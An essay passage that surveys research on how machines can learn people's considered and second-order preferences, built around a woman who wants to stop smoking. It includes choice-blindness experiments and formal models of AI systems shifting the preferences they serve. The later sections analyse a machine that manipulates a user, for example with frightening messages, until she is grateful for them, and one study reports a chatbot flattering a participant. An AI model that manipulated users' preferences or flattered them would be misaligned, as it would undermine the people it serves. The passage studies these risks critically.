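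In the farm study, the system's accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective dialogue. This measure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In the car study, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels scored 79 per cent in the car study but only 59 per cent in the farm study. The dialogue system needed four to six examples from each person.

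The dialogue also changed what some people thought. Five participants in the farm study reconsidered their definition of respect after the system suggested alternatives. Because everyone labelled the scenarios after the dialogue, the results show that the system could predict the views people ended up with, but not whether they held those views when they arrived.

These preferences are considered but still first-order, since participants judged how a farm worker or a car should behave, not what they themselves should want. If the machine had a similar conversation with the smoker and asked only which evenings went well, it would learn her considered view of smoking. It would have to ask about the craving itself to learn her view of it.

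*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems should record people's reasons as well as their preferences. If someone ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Adding preferences about preferences doesn't fully solve this, in their view, because somebody must still decide which conditions distort a person's judgement. They propose "thick" models of value, which represent why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she values. One approach they list treats values as policies of attention, roughly what a person looks out for when she chooses. With such a model, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

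Edelman and colleagues also explain why no method of asking is neutral. An interviewer who wants to know whether someone values integrity has to ask about particular conflicts, such as telling the truth when a lie would be kinder. Choosing those conflicts already requires an idea of what integrity is. Their proposal gives a machine a reason to ask the smoker why she wants to lose her craving, but they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. A record of her values would capture her second-order preferences only if it included what she thinks of her own wants.

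### Asking again later

People may judge advice differently once they have tried it. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event. Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

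Trust ratings fell in 32 of the 71 cases and rose in 8. The fall was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it is weak evidence because the researchers tested five qualities, which made it more likely that one would reach that level by chance. One participant lowered a rating after telling colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot had described and then learning that the policy no longer existed.

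Users didn't always know the consequences when they gave a second rating. The extension asked for that rating when the user opened an email that was on the same topic as the conversation and shared enough words with it. A booking confirmation might trigger the question before the traveller had seen the hotel. More than two thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework, so the study provides little evidence about choices with large or distant consequences.

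The repeated questions made at least one participant notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she decided to take its praise less seriously. If a rating fell for this reason, the drop would be partly a result of the study. As in the work by Blair and colleagues, the ratings express first-order judgements, here about chatbot answers.

### The feed people say they want

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared how people use a news feed with what they say they want from one. Young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed.

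The final sample of 20 people gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with them significantly more. This doesn't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers deliberately screened out four people who didn't have one. One innocent explanation for the gap is that a person can be curious about one conspiracy theory without wanting a feed full of them. One participant complained that after they liked a single post of this kind, the platform sent them a flood of others.

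In a follow-up interview, each participant designed a feed for one of three fictional people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. These feeds were even less like a feed ranked by engagement than randomly ordered feeds were. Kim and colleagues used fictional people so that participants would feel less need to make themselves look good. But participants were therefore saying what somebody else ought to see, which is closer to a social norm than to a preference of their own.

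The coins measure a considered first-order preference about feeds. Someone who gives no coins to celebrity gossip may wish she found it less tempting, or she may be happy to enjoy it when it turns up. Of these methods, only Ferreira's question comes close to measuring a second-order preference.

### Answers that the question creates

All of these methods assume that people have an answer or can find one by reflecting. People may instead make one up when someone asks.

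The form of a question can greatly change the answer. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, cite a survey that asked what was most important in preparing children for life. When a certain answer was on a list, 61.5 per cent of people picked it, but only 4.6 per cent gave a similar answer when they had to use their own words. The list may have reminded people of something they already believed, so the difference doesn't prove that they invented a view. But a machine that offered the smoker a list of possible attitudes to her craving could get a different answer from one that let her describe her attitude in her own words.

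Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice the switch, which the researchers call choice blindness. Some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

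In a later version, people saw the same pairs again. They repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56 per cent of the time after a swap, so believing they had preferred the other face made many of them choose it.

The researchers tried the same method on political opinions shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. People in the street stated which of two coalitions they intended to vote for and answered 12 questions on issues such as taxes. The experimenter secretly reversed some of the answers and asked people to explain them. Participants noticed only 20 per cent of the altered answers, and often gave coherent arguments for positions they had just rejected. When they stated their voting intention again, 10 per cent had switched their firm support from one coalition to the other, and another 22 per cent had gone from firm support to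 undecided. The researchers didn't record how participants voted.

So a person's ability to give reasons for a preference is poor evidence that she held it before someone asked. This is a problem for any method that relies on explanations, including Blair and colleagues' dialogues.

*Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) tested whether choosing something changes a preference even without a trick. In a large online experiment with a preregistered design and analysis, people first chose between a target lottery and another that was plainly better or plainly worse. For example, if the target gives an even chance of £10 or nothing, people will take it over an even chance of £8 or nothing, but reject it for an even chance of £12 or nothing. The researchers decided at random which alternative each person saw, so they controlled the choice without deceiving anyone. Participants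 then chose, for real money, between the target and a third lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

The two groups chose the target at almost identical rates the second time. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had taken the target the first time should have chosen it more often.

The results are compatible, because a person learns nothing about her tastes by taking £10 over £8, but in the card trick she is given false evidence about them and asked to defend it. The experiments suggest that a machine is more likely to change someone's preference by telling her what she prefers than by only giving her a choice. However, amounts of money are easy to compare, whereas wishes about a craving may be as vague as tastes in faces, and none of these experiments tested a second-order preference.

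There is also evidence that people's answers can contain information that their past choices lack. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied members of a film website who guessed how they would rate films they said they had not seen. For 551 guesses where the member later rated the film, the correlation between guess and rating was 0.69. The site's own predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, and stronger systems that the researchers trained reached 0.54 to 0.59.

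A guess might influence the later rating, for example if someone wants to be consistent. Chen and colleagues could check this because some members had rated a film years before and then reported that they had not seen it. Their guesses still correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the guesses can't have influenced, so the guesses did reflect something about people's tastes. However, members ignored 98.8 per cent of the prompts, and predicting one's enjoyment of a film may be much easier than judging one's own desires.

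### The machine as company

A machine that asks the smoker about her craving is part of the context in which she answers. If she thinks it disapproves, as her sister does, she may tell it what she tells her sister. She has a reason to think so if the machine has just shown her an advertisement for nicotine patches.

Unlike a researcher with a questionnaire, the machine also acts on her answer. Suppose she says yes one Sunday out of politeness. The machine stops buying cigarettes, and she smokes less because there are none in the house. A month later, it has a record of a woman who says she wants to stop and rarely smokes. It treats the drop in smoking as confirmation of her answer, although its own purchasing caused the drop. If it then reminds her that she wants to stop, she may come to believe it, much as people in the card experiment came to prefer the face they thought they had chosen.

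Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build this influence into a formal model. At each step t, the model contains the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b. The system's action a and the way it presents things to her, m, affect all three at the next step:

(x, θ, b) at t + 1 ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m at t).

The symbol ~ means that chance plays a part. For the smoker, buying patches is part of a, and the wording of the Sunday question is part of m. Kanwal and Tran separate the two because the system learns which actions to take, while designers and institutions determine how it interacts with people. Designers could therefore fix the wording of the question so that the machine can't experiment with it, though the wording would still affect her answer.

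### January, June and December

If the machine can change what the smoker wants, its designers must decide which of her preferences it should serve. Kanwal and Tran summarise a model of this problem that Carroll and colleagues published in 2024. The model treats the reward function, which is fixed in ordinary reinforcement learning, as a part of the situation that can change. An action can therefore affect both what happens to a person and how she will judge it.

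Suppose the smoker enjoyed smoking in January and had no wish to change. Now it is June, and she wishes she did not want to smoke. The machine is considering four plans for the rest of the year. One is to send her frightening messages about smoking every day. She would hate them at first, but they would turn her so completely against smoking that by December she would be grateful. The scores below are invented:

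| Plan | By her January preferences | By her June preferences | By the December preferences the plan would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy cigarettes every week | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Buy patches | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Send frightening messages | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Leave the shopping to her | 4 | 2 | 5 |

A machine that serves her initial preferences buys cigarettes. One that serves her current preferences buys patches, and one that serves her final preferences sends the messages. If U(p; θ) is the score of plan p by preferences θ, the three machines maximise

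U(p; θ_January), U(p; θ_June) and U(p; θ_December(p)).

In the last expression, p appears twice, because the plan determines both what happens to her and who judges it.

According to Kanwal and Tran, existing methods already favour preferences from different times. IRL favours the early preferences that people show in demonstrations. RLHF favours later ones, because people rate answers after seeing them. Recommender systems that maximise engagement favour people's preferences in the moment.

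Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious criterion, which accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. In the table, cigarettes fail this test in June, patches fail it in January, and the messages fail it in both months. Leaving the shopping to the woman is the only plan that passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would often recommend inaction in real situations. It would rule out the patches she wants in June because of her preferences in January.

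Serving initial preferences has a similar fault. In another of Ferreira's examples, Norah used to order pork chops and now orders a vegetarian roast because she has come to care about animal suffering. A machine that served her initial preferences would keep ordering pork chops.

Ferreira argues for judging by the preferences a person has at the time of the evaluation, because that respects her as she is now. But her current answer may reflect a passing state. Norah loved a theatre matinee last Wednesday, but she was out drinking last night, so today she says she wouldn't want to go again. A friend should leave her at home today but keep inviting her. Current preferences can also be unfair to a later self. Armstrong observes that young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. A machine that served a student's wish never to care about comfort might leave her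 badly prepared for being seventy.

The objection to final preferences is that they reward successful manipulation. The messages rank first in the table because they leave the woman most grateful, and a machine that could make her grateful for anything would have no reason to find out what she wants now.

### Approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran judge by the final state, but only as one test among several. Their system aims at the person's well-being over the whole period, which it has to estimate. It may use only plans that meet certain constraints, which they call meta-preferences. One of these, reflective endorsement, requires that the person's dissatisfaction with what happened be below a set limit at the end. Dissatisfaction here means that she would have preferred another course that was readily available.

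The frightening messages would pass this test, since the smoker is grateful for them in December. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, which could rule the messages out. But they regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so the limits can't forbid all of it. Designers would have to specify which influence is acceptable, and they can't use the smoker's approval in December to decide, because the influence may have produced it.

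Another constraint, inner coherence, limits the conflict, added up over time, between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure this conflict, including symmetric measures of how differently the two would guide her choices. Suppose the smoker's cravings would have her smoke on 90 per cent of evenings and her considered values on 27 per cent. The system could end the disagreement by weakening her cravings until both figures were 27, or by persuading her that smoking is fine, until both were 90. A symmetric measure would be zero in either case, so it doesn't favour the deeper commitment, though Kanwal and Tran's own example does. In it, someone whose long hours undermine the family life they were supposed to support might revise the goal of earning more.

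### Evidence from before the machine

Armstrong suggests that the machine learn only from data it could not have affected, such as the person's behaviour over the past year, and try to work out what her reward function was then. The frightening messages would gain it nothing, because they can't change how she spent her evenings last year.

This protection has two drawbacks. The machine would serve the preferences the woman had last year, which has the same disadvantage as serving her January preferences. The protection would also work best when the machine is new. After a year of ordering the groceries, the machine will have influenced the latest year of her behaviour, and its designers would have to choose between using that behaviour and relying on earlier evidence that gets older every month.

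Past behaviour may also not show what she endorsed. A willing smoker and an unwilling one could both spend their evenings as she does, and many people never make a commitment choice that would show which they are. Armstrong considers using the higher-order preferences she would have endorsed during the year if someone had asked. But somebody must then choose the imagined questions, and he accepts that this again leaves room for the machine's influence.

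The machine could look for things she said before it arrived, since Armstrong counts speech as behaviour that can reveal higher-order preferences. Perhaps she wrote to her sister two years ago that she wished she didn't want to smoke. Her sister may have prompted that message, even though the machine can't have.
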